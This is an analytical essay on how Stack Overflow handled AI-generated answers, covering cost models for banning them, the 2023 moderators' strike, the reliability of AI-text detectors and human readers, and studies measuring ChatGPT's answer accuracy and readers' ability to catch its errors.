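### If the moderators are wrong about accuracy or authorship

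Moderators rarely know p, so for a single decision they can use a good estimate of its average. If they think p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, they can use 0.7, and with the other numbers from the first case, removal is still the best choice. But once a ban is in place, moderators delete answers without learning whether they were correct, so they don't notice when the ban has become too strict. They could occasionally check a random sample. Checking a hundred answers would take 25 hours and give an estimate of p to within about ten percentage points.

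An average also hides differences between answers. Suppose a quick filter could split answers with p = 0.5 into two equal groups, one with p = 0.8 and the other with p = 0.2. With the other numbers from the first case, the site should leave up the better group, for a value of 0 per answer, and remove the other, for −2. The average is −1, so the filter is worth using if it takes less than one minute per answer. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) studies a related strategy, in which a quick but unreliable screen picks out the most promising items for slower checks. But a screen needs some sign of which answers are wrong, and the moderators complained that wrong AI answers look much like correct ones.

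The model also assumes that moderators identify AI answers perfectly. They enforced the bans using their own judgment and detection software, according to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning AI-generated Content* (2026), and both make mistakes. With each false positive, the site loses a human answer and perhaps the person who wrote it. In the first case, removing an AI answer is 8 minutes better than the next best option, so if a false positive loses the site the equivalent of 40 minutes, the ban breaks even at one false positive for every five AI answers removed. When p = 0.9, H = 40 and a post adds only 1, the margin is 1.1 minutes, and the ban breaks even at one false positive for every 36 removals. As AI improves, the ban is justified only if the rate of false positives falls.

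### Posters who do not check

A poster who checked each answer and dropped the wrong ones before posting would raise p. If AI is right half the time and the poster catches 80% of its errors, 83% of the posted answers are correct. That is above the 0.76 threshold, so the site should leave them up. The case for the ban in December 2022 therefore depended partly on whether posters checked their answers. Stack Overflow complained of posters "without the expertise or willingness to verify" what they posted.

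The network's points give posters little reason to check. Suppose a correct answer earns one upvote, worth 10 points, and a wrong one gets one downvote, which loses the poster 2. A poster who doesn't check expects 10p − 2(1 − p) points. One who checks and posts only correct answers expects 10p, minus the effort of checking. If p = 0.5 and H = 40, checking saves the poster one point and readers 20 minutes of harm, on average.

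*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a fuller version of the model, for employees who can do a task themselves, hand it to AI, or hand it over and check the result. In this version, rational employees may hand work over without checking it, because checking takes their own effort while the employer bears much of the harm from errors. An employee who is only slightly worse than a colleague at spotting errors may do no checking at all, while the colleague checks carefully.

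Freelancer.com, where programmers and other freelancers apply for short jobs, provides some evidence of how people treat AI drafts. In April 2023 the site gave some of them a tool that writes cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that most of the AI letters were sent with little or no editing, and that people who had previously written better letters spent longer revising them. People answering technical questions face a similar temptation to post AI text unread, though a technical answer is different from a cover letter.

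### What happens when effort stops being a signal

Voters can't see whether a poster has checked an answer. Before AI, they could guess from the writing, for a reason the economist Michael Spence explained in 1973. An action can reveal a hidden quality if it is easier for people who have that quality. Suppose a plausible answer takes an expert 10 minutes and a non-expert an hour, and each would spend up to half an hour for the reputation it is likely to earn. Only the expert will write one. If AI cuts the time to one minute for both, both will post, and a plausible answer is no longer evidence that its author is an expert.

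Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this effect on Freelancer.com. Before language models, a clearly more tailored application improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, and such applications predicted who would finish the job. After the models spread, tailored applications no longer predicted this. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market where applications reveal nothing about ability. In this market, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

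Cui and colleagues found that after the tool arrived, the correlation between tailored letters and replies from employers fell by 52%, and the correlation between workers' reputation scores and replies rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring or wages, so the losses may be smaller than the simulation suggests. If voters on Stack Overflow react the same way, they will rely more on an author's reputation, and newcomers with good answers will find it harder to get noticed.

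Experts may also respond by spending less time checking. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models journal editors who can't observe a submission's quality directly and rely partly on how ambitious it is. Once ambitious-looking work becomes easy to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, and an hour of reviewing establishes less of value. Reviewers then give less time, which reduces the amount of verified knowledge further. Achim proves that past some point, making work easier to produce stops helping and can do harm, even if editors respond in the best possible way, but that this harm wouldn't occur if editors could see quality directly. The proof doesn't establish how close any real journal is to that point, but volunteers on a question-and-answer site can leave as easily as reviewers can.

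Achim suggests fees that rise with the ambition of the submission. Another remedy is a quota on submissions. Lawford (2026) shows in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that a quota makes authors pick their best work, so nobody has to detect AI or judge quality in advance. If the quality of an author's manuscripts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best K out of M have an average quality of 1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1)). An author with ten manuscripts who may submit two will send work with an average quality of 0.86, compared with 0.5 for all ten.

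A quota works only if authors can rank their own work. A mathematician can probably tell which two of ten draft answers are most likely to be correct. Someone who pastes ten AI answers on a subject they don't know would have to pick two at random, so the average would stay at 0.5.

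## The 2023 moderators' strike and the problem of identifying AI text

Moderators can enforce a ban on AI answers only if they can tell which posts AI wrote. In May 2023, Stack Exchange, Inc. decided that its moderators couldn't, and told them to stop acting on their own judgment of whether a post was AI-written. A week later, many of them began a strike that lasted two months.

### Two versions of one instruction

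Moderators received the instruction on Monday, 29 May, a public holiday in the United States. According to a post quoted by DevClass, they were notified in an unusual way, through pinned messages in their chat rooms that directed them to a private forum to read it. Stack Exchange (2023) did not publish the full text until 26 July, eight weeks later.

The company told moderators to accept only an author's voluntary admission as evidence that AI had written a post. Obvious leftover chatbot text, such as a sentence about ChatGPT's training cutoff date, counted as an admission. Scores from detection programs didn't count, and neither did writing style, the timing of a user's answers or a moderator's intuition. Moderators had to decline reports based on such evidence, and they weren't allowed to ask suspected users to confess.

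Moderators could still suspend people who kept posting bad answers, provided they gave bad quality as the reason. In practice, this replaced a rule about where answers came from with a rule about their quality, so experts again had to read the answers, which the moderators had written the 2022 ban to avoid.

The next day the company posted a shorter public version. In it, the company announced "a very strict standard of evidence" for suspensions but didn't explain what evidence would meet it. Users could easily conclude that moderators were still allowed to delete AI answers as long as they didn't suspend anyone. Staff had privately ruled out deletion too, but moderators didn't have permission to share the text that showed this.

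On 5 June, moderators and other contributors published an open letter and stopped work. They objected that the company had in effect allowed nearly all AI answers, overruled policies that individual sites had chosen, and told the public something different from what it told moderators. More than 1,600 people eventually signed. The volunteers who run SmokeDetector, a program that finds spam across the network, took it offline.

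### The company's tests of detection programs

The company had run two detection programs on posts from before ChatGPT's release, so that any flag would be a false positive. The programs flagged 32% of the posts, give or take six percentage points. If moderators acted only when both programs agreed, the error rate fell to about 12%, which the company still considered too high.

On 7 June, the company's vice-president for community, Philippe, gave more detail in *GPT on the platform*. His staff had run one of the programs, which gives each text a score between 0 and 1, on 500 older answers of at least 400 characters. With a cutoff of 0.5, it wrongly flagged about one answer in 5.5, and with 0.9, one in 13. The company wanted fewer than one in 50, which required a cutoff of 0.9975. The sample was too small to measure the error rate at that cutoff with any precision.

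A user who posts as kaya3 replied that a strict cutoff makes a detection program miss many AI answers, but that this is no reason to forbid using the program. Some rapid Covid tests miss a large share of infections, but doctors still learn something from a positive result.

The moderators mainly replied that they didn't rely on AI detectors. They said it had been clear on Stack Overflow within weeks of ChatGPT's release that detectors were unreliable. Practice probably varied between sites, because Server Fault's early ban listed a positive detector score as one of its two signs of AI text. The company also argued that people had learned what AI text sounds like partly from bad detectors and would repeat the detectors' mistakes. That could well be true of some users who reported posts, but the company gave no evidence that it was true of moderators who had handled thousands of cases.

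The most serious charge was bias. The company cited research in which detectors misclassified between 45% and 80% of texts by non-native English speakers. It then compared its own suspensions for AI use with user activity in each country. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions as their share of activity would predict, users in Bangladesh 2.7 times, and users in India 1.75 times. Users in the United States, Britain, Sweden and Australia received 0.6 times as many as predicted.

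These ratios would show bias only if people in every country used AI equally often. Critics pointed to the company's own 2023 survey of developers, in which 83.6% of Indian respondents used AI tools or planned to. People who find English hard also have more reason to let a chatbot reword their answers, which Stack Overflow forbids. But detectors, and readers who judge text the same way, are also most likely to wrongly flag these people's writing. To separate heavier AI use from wrongful flagging, the company would have needed to know how many suspensions in each country were mistakes.

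### How many flagged posts AI really wrote

A detector that wrongly flags only a small share of human answers can still be wrong about many of the answers it flags. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 answers, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 45 AI answers and about 47 of the 950 human ones, so about 49% of the flagged answers are AI-written. A moderator who deleted everything the detector flagged would remove slightly more human answers than AI answers.

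In its private instruction, the company estimated that at least one of two detectors would flag about half of all human posts, but it mistakenly restated this as half of flagged posts being human. If 50 of 1,000 answers were AI-generated, the detectors would flag about 475 of the 950 human answers. Even if they also caught all 50 AI answers, about 90% of the flagged posts would be human, so the company had a stronger case against using detectors this way than it realized.

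The table gives the share of flagged answers that AI really wrote, for a detector that catches 90% of AI answers.

| AI answers per 1,000 checked | 5% false positives | 2% false positives | 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 18% | 47% |
| 50 | 49% | 70% | 90% |
| 500 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

A detector that wrongly flags 2% of human-written answers is at the company's limit of one in 50. If AI writes five answers in every 1,000 and moderators run this detector on all of them, more than four flags in five will be wrong. The detector is much more reliable if moderators use it only on posts they already suspect. Perhaps half of the accounts that post five long answers on unrelated subjects within an hour are using AI. If so, 98% of the flags on those accounts will be right.

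Checking several posts by one author also helps, but less than it would if a detector's errors were independent. With independent errors, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human posts would flag three in a row by the same human author only once in 8,000 times. The actual rate is higher because the errors come from the author's style, which is much the same in every post. The company warned that a false positive on one answer makes others by that user more likely.

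### The estimate of 10 to 15 AI answers a day

Philippe also estimated, without using detectors, that Stack Overflow was receiving only 10 to 15 AI answers on a typical day in June 2023, or 70 to 100 a week.

He based the estimate on saved drafts. The site stores a copy of an unfinished answer several seconds after its author stops typing. Someone who composes an answer on the site pauses often and leaves several drafts, while someone who pastes from ChatGPT leaves few. Many people write elsewhere and paste in the result, so the number of drafts can't show whether any single answer is AI text. But if the share of answers with few drafts rises across the site, pasted AI text is a likely reason.

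For example, suppose 20% of human answers (an invented figure) and all AI answers have few drafts. If 22% of all answers in one week have few drafts, AI wrote 2.5% of that week's answers, since 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.975 = 0.22. If the share with few drafts falls slightly below 20% by chance, the estimate is negative, as the company's sometimes was. In early 2023 the company put the actual number of AI answers at about 2.5% of the total, or 700 a week, before the number dropped sharply.

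The method works only if people who post AI answers keep the same habits, and they had good reasons to change them. Moderators were suspending them, and the site sometimes made people who pasted too quickly prove they were human. New users had to wait 30 minutes between answers, which gave them time to edit. Several contributors had seen AI answers with properly formatted code and with ChatGPT's usual opening and closing lines removed or rewritten. The site can save a draft each time someone pauses during such editing. In the example, if AI users edit so much that only 20% of their answers have few drafts, the estimate falls to zero, however many answers they post.

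The company had checked its measure against others when AI posting was at its peak. As kaya3 pointed out, that check couldn't show that the measure still worked months later. Philippe accepted that users might have learned to hide their AI use but thought the evidence for this was weak. Within hours of his post, a commenter reported that one user had posted 14 apparent ChatGPT answers in the past hour, about as many as the company expected from the whole site in a day. One user is weak evidence about a weekly average, but such cases should have been rare if the company's estimate was right, and others described similar ones.

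Even if the estimate was correct, the company's conclusion didn't follow from it. kaya3 argued that bad answers stay on the site until somebody removes them, and that they collect upvotes from readers who don't notice the errors. At 70 to 100 a week, 3,600 to 5,200 would accumulate in a year. If each took 15 minutes to check, experts would need 18 to 25 hours a week to keep up.

### What the suspension figures could show

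The company used its low estimate mainly to argue that moderators were suspending innocent people. Before ChatGPT, about 0.4% of people who posted three or more answers in a week were suspended within the next three weeks. After the company let moderators suspend users for a first AI offense, the figure rose to 6.6%. If all these people had used AI, and each had posted only three AI answers, the site would have been receiving at least 330 AI answers a week. The draft measure showed fewer than 100, so Philippe inferred that many suspensions were false positives.

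The gap between 330 and 100 disappears if the draft measure missed most AI answers. The figures also don't show that moderators were removing established contributors. Only 32% of the people who posted at least three answers in a week had done so in any of the previous eight weeks. A newcomer who pasted in five answers one evening was counted in this group, as were most of the users Physics Stack Exchange had warned, who had posted about five answers each on a single day. Critics asked how many of the suspended accounts were new, and that number would have helped settle the matter more than anything in the company's post.

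Philippe also suspected that suspensions were driving answerers away. The number of people posting three or more answers a week had fallen by 42% since ChatGPT's release, even though there were about 18 new questions a week for each of them. But starball, a user who analyzed the site's public data, found that the decline in frequent askers had sped up even more than the decline in frequent answerers. This suggests that people were taking their questions to ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow, which suspensions would not explain.

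More questions per frequent answerer need not mean that questions were plentiful, either. In an example by kaya3, 50 people answer one question a day and ten enthusiasts answer five each, so together they answer all 100 questions asked that day. The supply then falls to 60 questions a day, and 15 of the casual answerers and five of the enthusiasts leave. The remaining people still answer every question, but the number of questions per enthusiast rises from ten to twelve.

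### Nobody had measured the moderators' accuracy

The company said that it couldn't confirm many of the AI suspensions that users appealed, though it could nearly always confirm other kinds, but it gave no number in public. Stack Overflow's moderators searched their records and found only three cases in which staff had asked them about an AI suspension. In the first, the user had admitted to using ChatGPT. In the second, staff accepted the moderators' evidence. In the third, staff agreed that the user probably wasn't writing each answer for the question it was posted under.

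The two sides found out why there were so few such cases when they negotiated an end to the strike. Internal guidance had told staff almost never to contact moderators about their decisions. Moderators had been sending suspended users to staff because they thought staff were investigating appeals properly. Staff were reviewing each case without asking the moderator who had made the decision, so it's not surprising that they often failed to find the evidence.

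That weakens the company's case, but it doesn't show that the moderators were accurate. They said they were confident and challenged the company to name a wrongful suspension. It couldn't, because it had no reliable way to establish who had written a text, and neither did the moderators. A wrongly suspended newcomer might leave, and one who appealed would find it very hard to prove that they hadn't used AI.

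A blind test would have been the obvious way to check whether moderators could identify AI text, and they had offered to take one. One user suggested taking 100 questions from before 2020, adding a ChatGPT answer to half of them and asking moderators to pick out the AI answers. Others wanted the test to include several posts per author, since moderators also look at an account's history. The company hadn't run any such test before it issued the instruction.

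### Grievances older than ChatGPT

Arguments about error rates don't usually lead to strikes. In *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023), Jon Ericson traced his decision to September 2019, when the company removed Monica Cellio from her moderator positions. Days later, an employee told a reporter that Cellio had violated the code of conduct. After protests, the company promised in writing that moderators could comment on new policies before they took effect, but it gave them no comment period for the May 2023 instruction.

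Wu and colleagues studied the strike using 2,070 messages from the network's main meta site and 14 interviews with current and former users, moderators and employees. They found that relations between the company and its contributors had been getting worse for years, mainly because the company disregarded the role contributors expected to have in running the sites. They concluded that AI caused an emergency, but that the earlier loss of loyalty was "inextricable" from the reasons for the strike. Contributors were also angry that the company had stopped publishing its regular copies of the network's data. This concern about ownership returned in a 2024 protest over licensing their answers to AI companies.

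Wu and colleagues explain the choice to strike using the economist Albert Hirschman's theory that unhappy members of an organization can either leave or complain. A strike falls between the two, and people often resort to it when they have no good alternative to move to. Some contributors did move to smaller sites such as Codidact, but none of these had Stack Overflow's archive or readership.

Interviews can show what people resented, but not how much each grievance contributed to the strike. People who have fallen out with a company also tend to remember its earlier faults. Still, many of the terms on which the strikers settled had nothing to do with AI, which fits this account. *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the strike as a struggle over power, in which moderators used the platform's own features against its owner.

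### The settlement

Three elected representatives of the strikers and three company representatives negotiated for several weeks on a private chat server. They announced an agreement on 2 August 2023. Striking moderators then voted 50 to 0 to end the strike, and other participants voted 130 to 7 to end it. The organizers called it off on 7 August.

Under the agreement, moderators can remove a post as AI-written if it shows one sign that almost never occurs in human writing (a strong indicator) or several that are common in AI text but also occur elsewhere (weak indicators). Moderators must be able to give their reasons if staff ask, but they don't have to file them each time. They warn a user first and suspend only if the user continues, whereas the company had previously allowed immediate 30-day suspensions.

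A working group of moderators, staff and experienced users proposes and defines new indicators. The company's researchers help test them for accuracy, and a member of staff must approve each one before moderators can rely on it. The company also agreed to test how well moderators recognize AI text, rigorously enough that it could publish the results.

Indicators, like upvotes, can be compared by how much they change the odds. A strong indicator might appear in 60% of AI answers and 0.1% of human ones, which would multiply the odds that AI wrote an answer by 600. If one answer in 20 is AI-written to begin with, the odds go from 1:19 to about 32:1, or a 97% chance. A weak indicator that multiplies the odds by 4 raises the chance from 5% to only 17%, but three of them raise it to 77% if they are independent. Often they won't be, because someone who writes formally probably also uses tidy headings,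 and a moderator who counts both as separate evidence will be too confident.

The rest of the agreement concerned how the company makes decisions. Moderators now get at least seven business days to comment before a binding policy takes effect, and staff can't require moderators to act against users unless a public policy supports the action. When users appeal, staff can ask the moderator for an explanation. A few days after the announcement, Philippe formally withdrew the May instruction and apologized to moderators who felt it had accused them of racism.

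### Why the indicators are secret

After a vote, the moderators asked Stack Exchange to leave the list of indicators out of the interim policy it published that August, and it did. Philippe was willing to release some of the indicators if moderators wanted that, but he advised against it because the list "could be a road map to defeating them".

Publishing an indicator would make it much less useful. If AI users learned about the strong indicator in the example above and deleted it from most of their posts, it might appear in 3% of AI answers instead of 60%. Finding it would still be fairly good evidence, because it would multiply the odds that an answer was AI-written by 30. But moderators would catch only the few users who were careless enough to leave it in.

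Some signs of AI text are so obvious that publishing them would do no harm, such as the author calling itself a language model. But anyone who wants to avoid detection already knows to delete that.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A user who gets a warning can't explain why a particular sign is innocent in their case, and nobody outside the group can check how often an indicator is wrong. The network also keeps its methods for detecting voting fraud secret, but voting fraud leaves a record of votes that staff can examine, whereas an accusation about writing may rest on the text alone. The internal accuracy tests and the right of appeal therefore matter more for accusations about writing.

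### Detectors and human readers since 2025

The detectors that the company rejected in 2023 are a poor guide to the best ones available now. In tests published in 2025 on a large collection of texts, the commercial detector Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI text or AI text for human writing, whichever AI model had produced it. It did nearly as well on passages of fewer than 50 words and on text rewritten by a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, did better than an open-source one, but only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing many AI texts.

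In *The Case Against AI Detectors*, however, Bowdoin's Hastings Initiative advises teachers not to use detectors at all. It cites a 2026 study in which accuracy varied with the text's length, its type, and whether a person and an AI had written it together. It also cites a 2025 study in which detectors often gave very different scores when they analyzed the same text twice, and repeats the concern about non-native speakers, based on 2023 research.

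These findings are compatible because they concern different detectors and kinds of text. A moderator may do very well with the best detector available but badly with one picked at random. Mixed authorship is a particular problem for Stack Overflow, where a user may write the explanation and have AI write the code, or the other way round. A short piece of code may contain no clue to whether a person or AI wrote it.

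Some people are very good at recognizing AI text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer tested this in 2025 with 300 non-fiction articles in English. The majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for their own writing was wrong about only one article. These five noticed typical AI vocabulary, formality and a lack of originality. People who seldom used chatbots did little better than chance.

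So the company was probably wrong to assume in 2023 that people can't tell AI text from human text, and the moderators had some reason for their confidence. A moderator who has read thousands of suspected AI answers is more like the experienced readers in this experiment than the inexperienced ones. But those readers judged whole articles, and their best result took five people per text. A single moderator judging a three-sentence answer has less evidence.

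### Whether identification is cheap enough for an origin rule

In the model, when AI was often wrong, a ban was worthwhile if the site removed no more than one human answer by mistake for every five AI answers. When AI was more accurate and a pasted answer added little, the limit was one for every 36.

Suppose AI wrote 50 of every 1,000 new answers, and moderators check them all with a detector that catches 90% of AI answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones. For every 1,000 answers, they will remove 45 AI answers and about five human ones, or one mistake for every nine correct removals. That is good enough in the first case but not in the second. If they check only suspicious posts, half of which are AI-written, they will make one mistake for every 180 correct removals, which is good enough in both cases.

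An origin rule is therefore much easier to defend now than it was in 2023, as long as moderators use a good detector to confirm a suspicion and review the whole account before suspending anyone. It's harder to defend if every post is checked automatically, especially if a detector's score alone can lead to a suspension. A forum that only uses scores to label posts can accept more errors, because a mislabeled answer stays on the site.

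The rule will also never catch everyone who breaks it, because someone who rewrites AI text thoroughly can usually get it past a moderator. Rewriting takes time, which limits how many answers they can post, but disguising an answer doesn't make it more likely to be correct. Humanizers, which rewrite AI text automatically, could remove that limit. In the 2025 tests, Pangram could still detect their output, while the other detectors had mixed results.

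## Tests of answer accuracy and of readers' ability to notice errors

Stack Overflow's moderators claimed that ChatGPT's answers were too rarely correct and that the wrong ones looked good. They gave no figures, but researchers soon tested both claims. The results concern three quantities that are easy to confuse: how often answers are wrong, how likely a reader is to notice an error, and how long a competent reader takes to find one.

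The accuracy of answers and readers' ability to notice errors can change independently. If a model invents a function that doesn't exist, anyone who runs the code gets an error message at once. If it recommends the wrong kind of database lock, the code may run for months before two users save the same record at the same moment and expose the error. A newer model that no longer invents functions but still picks the wrong lock makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to notice.

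### Half of ChatGPT's answers contained an error in 2023

For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They drew roughly equal numbers from the most viewed tenth of the site's questions, the middle of the ranking and the least viewed tenth. They also balanced the sample by date (before or after ChatGPT's release) and by type (conceptual, how-to or debugging).

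The researchers entered each question in a new chat session and kept the first answer. Two of them then labeled the answers sentence by sentence, using the asker's accepted answer, official documentation and tutorials as references. They practiced on small batches and revised their definitions until they mostly agreed, then divided the rest. An answer counted as correct only if it contained no error of fact, concept, code or terminology.

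By that standard, 52% of the answers were wrong. Of the wrong answers, 54% had conceptual errors, which usually meant that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. Factual errors appeared in 36%, code errors in 28% and wrong terminology in 12%, and some answers had more than one kind of error. One asker wrote that a web page's file upload area wasn't working. ChatGPT suggested checking the file's path and the browser's security rules, but the page only needed an identifier on its upload field. Every sentence in an answer like this can be true even if the answer doesn't solve the asker's problem, so a reader has to check it against the question to find the error.

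Syntax errors, which a computer reports automatically, made up only 2% of the code errors. Wrong logic made up 48%, and misuse of libraries or functions 39%. In one example, a loop kept lowering a variable until the program divided by zero.

ChatGPT made more errors on less viewed and newer questions, where the site's voters are also least help. It got 45% of the most viewed questions wrong and 58% of the least viewed. The error rate was 47% for questions posted before ChatGPT's release and 58% for later ones, probably because its training data contained less material relevant to the later ones. The overall error rate of 52% comes from a deliberately balanced sample, so the rate among answers people posted on the site could have been higher or lower.

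### The error rate depends on what counts as an error

A slightly older model did much better in a different test. In *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2024) gave 100 JavaScript and 100 Python questions to text-davinci-003, a model from the GPT-3 family. The questions came from 2022, after the model's training data ended in June 2021, so it could not have memorized the answers. It got 71% of the JavaScript questions and 75% of the Python ones right.

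Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Hasan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it proposed the same solution as the accepted answer, matched another answer that users had upvoted, produced the desired result when run, or agreed with the documentation. An answer with working code and one misused term in the explanation would pass this test but fail the stricter one. They also used only questions whose accepted answer contained code, which left out many conceptual questions.

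A question counted as a failure if the model gave no usable answer. The model answered 82 of the JavaScript questions, 71 of them correctly, and 95 of the Python questions, 75 of them correctly. So 13% of its JavaScript answers and 21% of its Python answers were wrong. A programmer deciding whether to ask the model would care about all 100 questions in each language, but a site that receives pasted answers should use these lower error rates, because nobody posts a blank answer.

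The choice of standard can decide whether a ban makes sense. In the cost model's example of a fairly harmless question, a site that cannot check answers should leave AI answers up if more than 76% are correct. Text-davinci-003 passes that threshold in both languages under the lenient standard, at 87% and 79%, but GPT-3.5 falls well below it under the strict standard, at 48%. The lenient standard suits readers who only want working code, while readers trying to learn from the explanation need something closer to the strict one.

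Both studies relied partly on accepted answers, which are an imperfect measure of correctness. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), human raters who saw only the text of the questions and answers picked the accepted answer as best 66% of the time. The accepted answers they passed over were not necessarily wrong, since a question may have more than one correct answer and the asker had a chance to try the solution. But marking an AI answer down for differing from the accepted one will sometimes penalize the better answer.

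In *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024) scored AI answers by their similarity to accepted ones. They gave GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's LLaMA-2 model 384 questions from the five months before ChatGPT's release and 384 from the five months after. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how closely the lists matched. GPT-3.5 came significantly closer to the human answers than LLaMA-2 did. Both models did well in most subjects but had more trouble with software frameworks and libraries.

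Such a score can compare models over hundreds of questions without an expert reading the answers, but it can't give an error rate. For the earlier problem of removing duplicates from a Python list while keeping its order, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` is correct and `list(set(items))` is wrong, though the two look much alike. A correct solution that uses a loop looks quite different from either. Kabir and colleagues found that 78% of ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent with the accepted answer in some way, while 52% were wrong. So at least 26% of the answers were different but correct, more than half of all the correct ones.

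### Readers missed about four errors in ten

Kabir and colleagues recruited 12 people by word of mouth to find out whether programmers notice the errors. Eleven were students and one was a software engineer, and all had three to eight years of programming experience. Each saw up to eight questions, each with a ChatGPT answer and a human answer shown in random order with identical formatting. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. Participants could run the code and search the web, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT.

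Participants failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time. All of them had tested code from at least one answer, so they weren't judging by appearance alone. They did worst when checking an answer meant setting up a program or reading long documentation. Seven said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching its errors, but in a group this small only a very strong link would have been detectable.

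A separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers helps explain why the errors were convincing. ChatGPT's answers used 24% more causal words, such as "because", than the human answers, and 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps". They also warned readers about the side effects of a solution less often. People who are unsure of an answer often let it show, which can alert readers to a possible error, but ChatGPT's wrong answers contained fewer of these clues.

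Participants preferred the ChatGPT answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so picking among them at random would have produced a wrong one about 63% of the time. With only about 20 such choices, the difference could easily be chance. On average, participants did rate the human answers as more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2.

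The 39% is also a rough figure. The study collected 56 pairs of ratings. If participants saw wrong answers in the same proportion as in the full set, about 35 of those pairs included a wrong answer, and participants missed about 14 of them. A sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of about 23% to 55%, even before allowing for each person having given several ratings.

Even so, the result can be compared with the earlier estimates of how much an upvote raises the odds that an answer is correct. Suppose readers like these upvote the 39% of wrong answers they fail to recognize, and 90% of correct ones (an invented figure). Each upvote would then multiply the odds by 0.9/0.39, or about 2.3. If 48% of answers are correct to begin with, an upvoted one has a 68% chance of being correct. The site's real voters may do better, since many of them have the same problem and can try the solution,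 or worse, since nobody asks them to spend even a minute checking.

The participants were better at telling who had written an answer than at telling whether it was right. They identified the ChatGPT answer 81% of the time, mostly from its formal language, length and tidy structure. This partly supports the moderators' decision to judge authorship instead of correctness. But participants knew that exactly one of the two answers came from ChatGPT, so guessing would have been right half the time. A moderator judging a single answer often has no human answer to compare it with, and has to consider that its author may just write formally.

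### How long a careful check takes

Participants had 20 minutes in total and got through about five questions on average. They spent about two minutes on each answer, including the time to fill in ratings. The 39% is therefore the share of errors that fairly experienced students missed in a quick check, and a longer check should catch more.

The time researchers spent labeling answers gives an idea of how much longer. Kabir and colleagues spent about 216 person-hours on 517 answers, or 25 minutes per answer. That included agreeing on definitions and labeling wordiness and completeness as well as errors. In the GPT-3 test, the first author, who had nine years' experience with JavaScript and five with Python, spent 140 hours studying the whole collection and then 80 hours on 200 questions, or 24 minutes each. The second rater, a research assistant, spent about 200 hours on the same questions,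 or about an hour each.

These averages suggest that the 15 or 20 minutes assumed in the earlier examples was not too pessimistic. They probably overstate the time a specialist would need in their own field, because the raters had to check answers on whatever topics came up. But the raters also had an accepted answer to compare with, which someone checking the first answer to a new question doesn't have. The averages also combine answers that fail as soon as someone runs them with answers that take an afternoon to disprove.

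### What newer models change

The error rates from 2023 describe models that are long out of date. In a first attempt to measure progress, Kabir and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. They didn't test whether GPT-4 made new mistakes on questions that GPT-3.5 had got right. If it made none, its error rate on the full set would have been about 37%, though with only 21 questions tested, anything from about 25% to 46% is plausible.

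*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions of technical terms, some of them deliberately falsified. GPT-5.2 caught about 96% of the false ones, which shows that a recent model can reliably catch the kind of factual error that appeared in many of ChatGPT's answers in 2023. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 gets 4% of Stack Overflow questions wrong, because spotting a false definition is easier to score than answering a programmer's question and doesn't require finding a bug in somebody else's code.

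How answers are scored still matters with these models. GPT-5.2 caught almost the same share of false definitions with the reasoning it had learned in training as with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. But its explanations were almost always right with the trained reasoning, while with the prompt alone it sometimes reached the correct verdict for a faulty reason. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed this improvement, which could matter a good deal on a question-and-answer site, where later readers learn from the explanation.

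Repeating the 2023 test with a current model would give the most direct comparison, but the 517 questions and the researchers' labels have been public for years, so a newer model may have trained on them. Even GPT-3.5 did 11 percentage points better on questions from before its release. A fair test would need new questions, and people would have to work out the correct answers.

### Rare errors cost more to find

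Each error takes longer to find as errors become rarer. If the share of wrong answers is q and each check takes V minutes, a checker who never misses an error reads an average of 1/q answers to find each one, which takes V/q minutes. The table sets V at 25 minutes, the figure from the 2023 labeling.

| Wrong answers | Answers read per error found | Time per error found | Errors in 1,000 answers |
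|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50 minutes | 500 |
| 10% | 10 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 100 |
| 2% | 50 | 20 hours 50 minutes | 20 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 83 hours 20 minutes | 5 |

Checking all 1,000 answers takes 417 hours whatever the error rate. Readers of an unchecked site are much better off when 2% of answers are wrong than when 50% are. But an expert who volunteers an evening to look for errors would probably find two or three at the 50% rate and none at 2%.

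Checking is better than leaving answers up only if an error would take readers at least as long to recover from as it takes to find. That threshold is 50 minutes at an error rate of 50%, and nearly 21 hours at 2%. At the lower error rate, a site could reasonably stop checking advice about formatting dates but keep checking advice about storing passwords.

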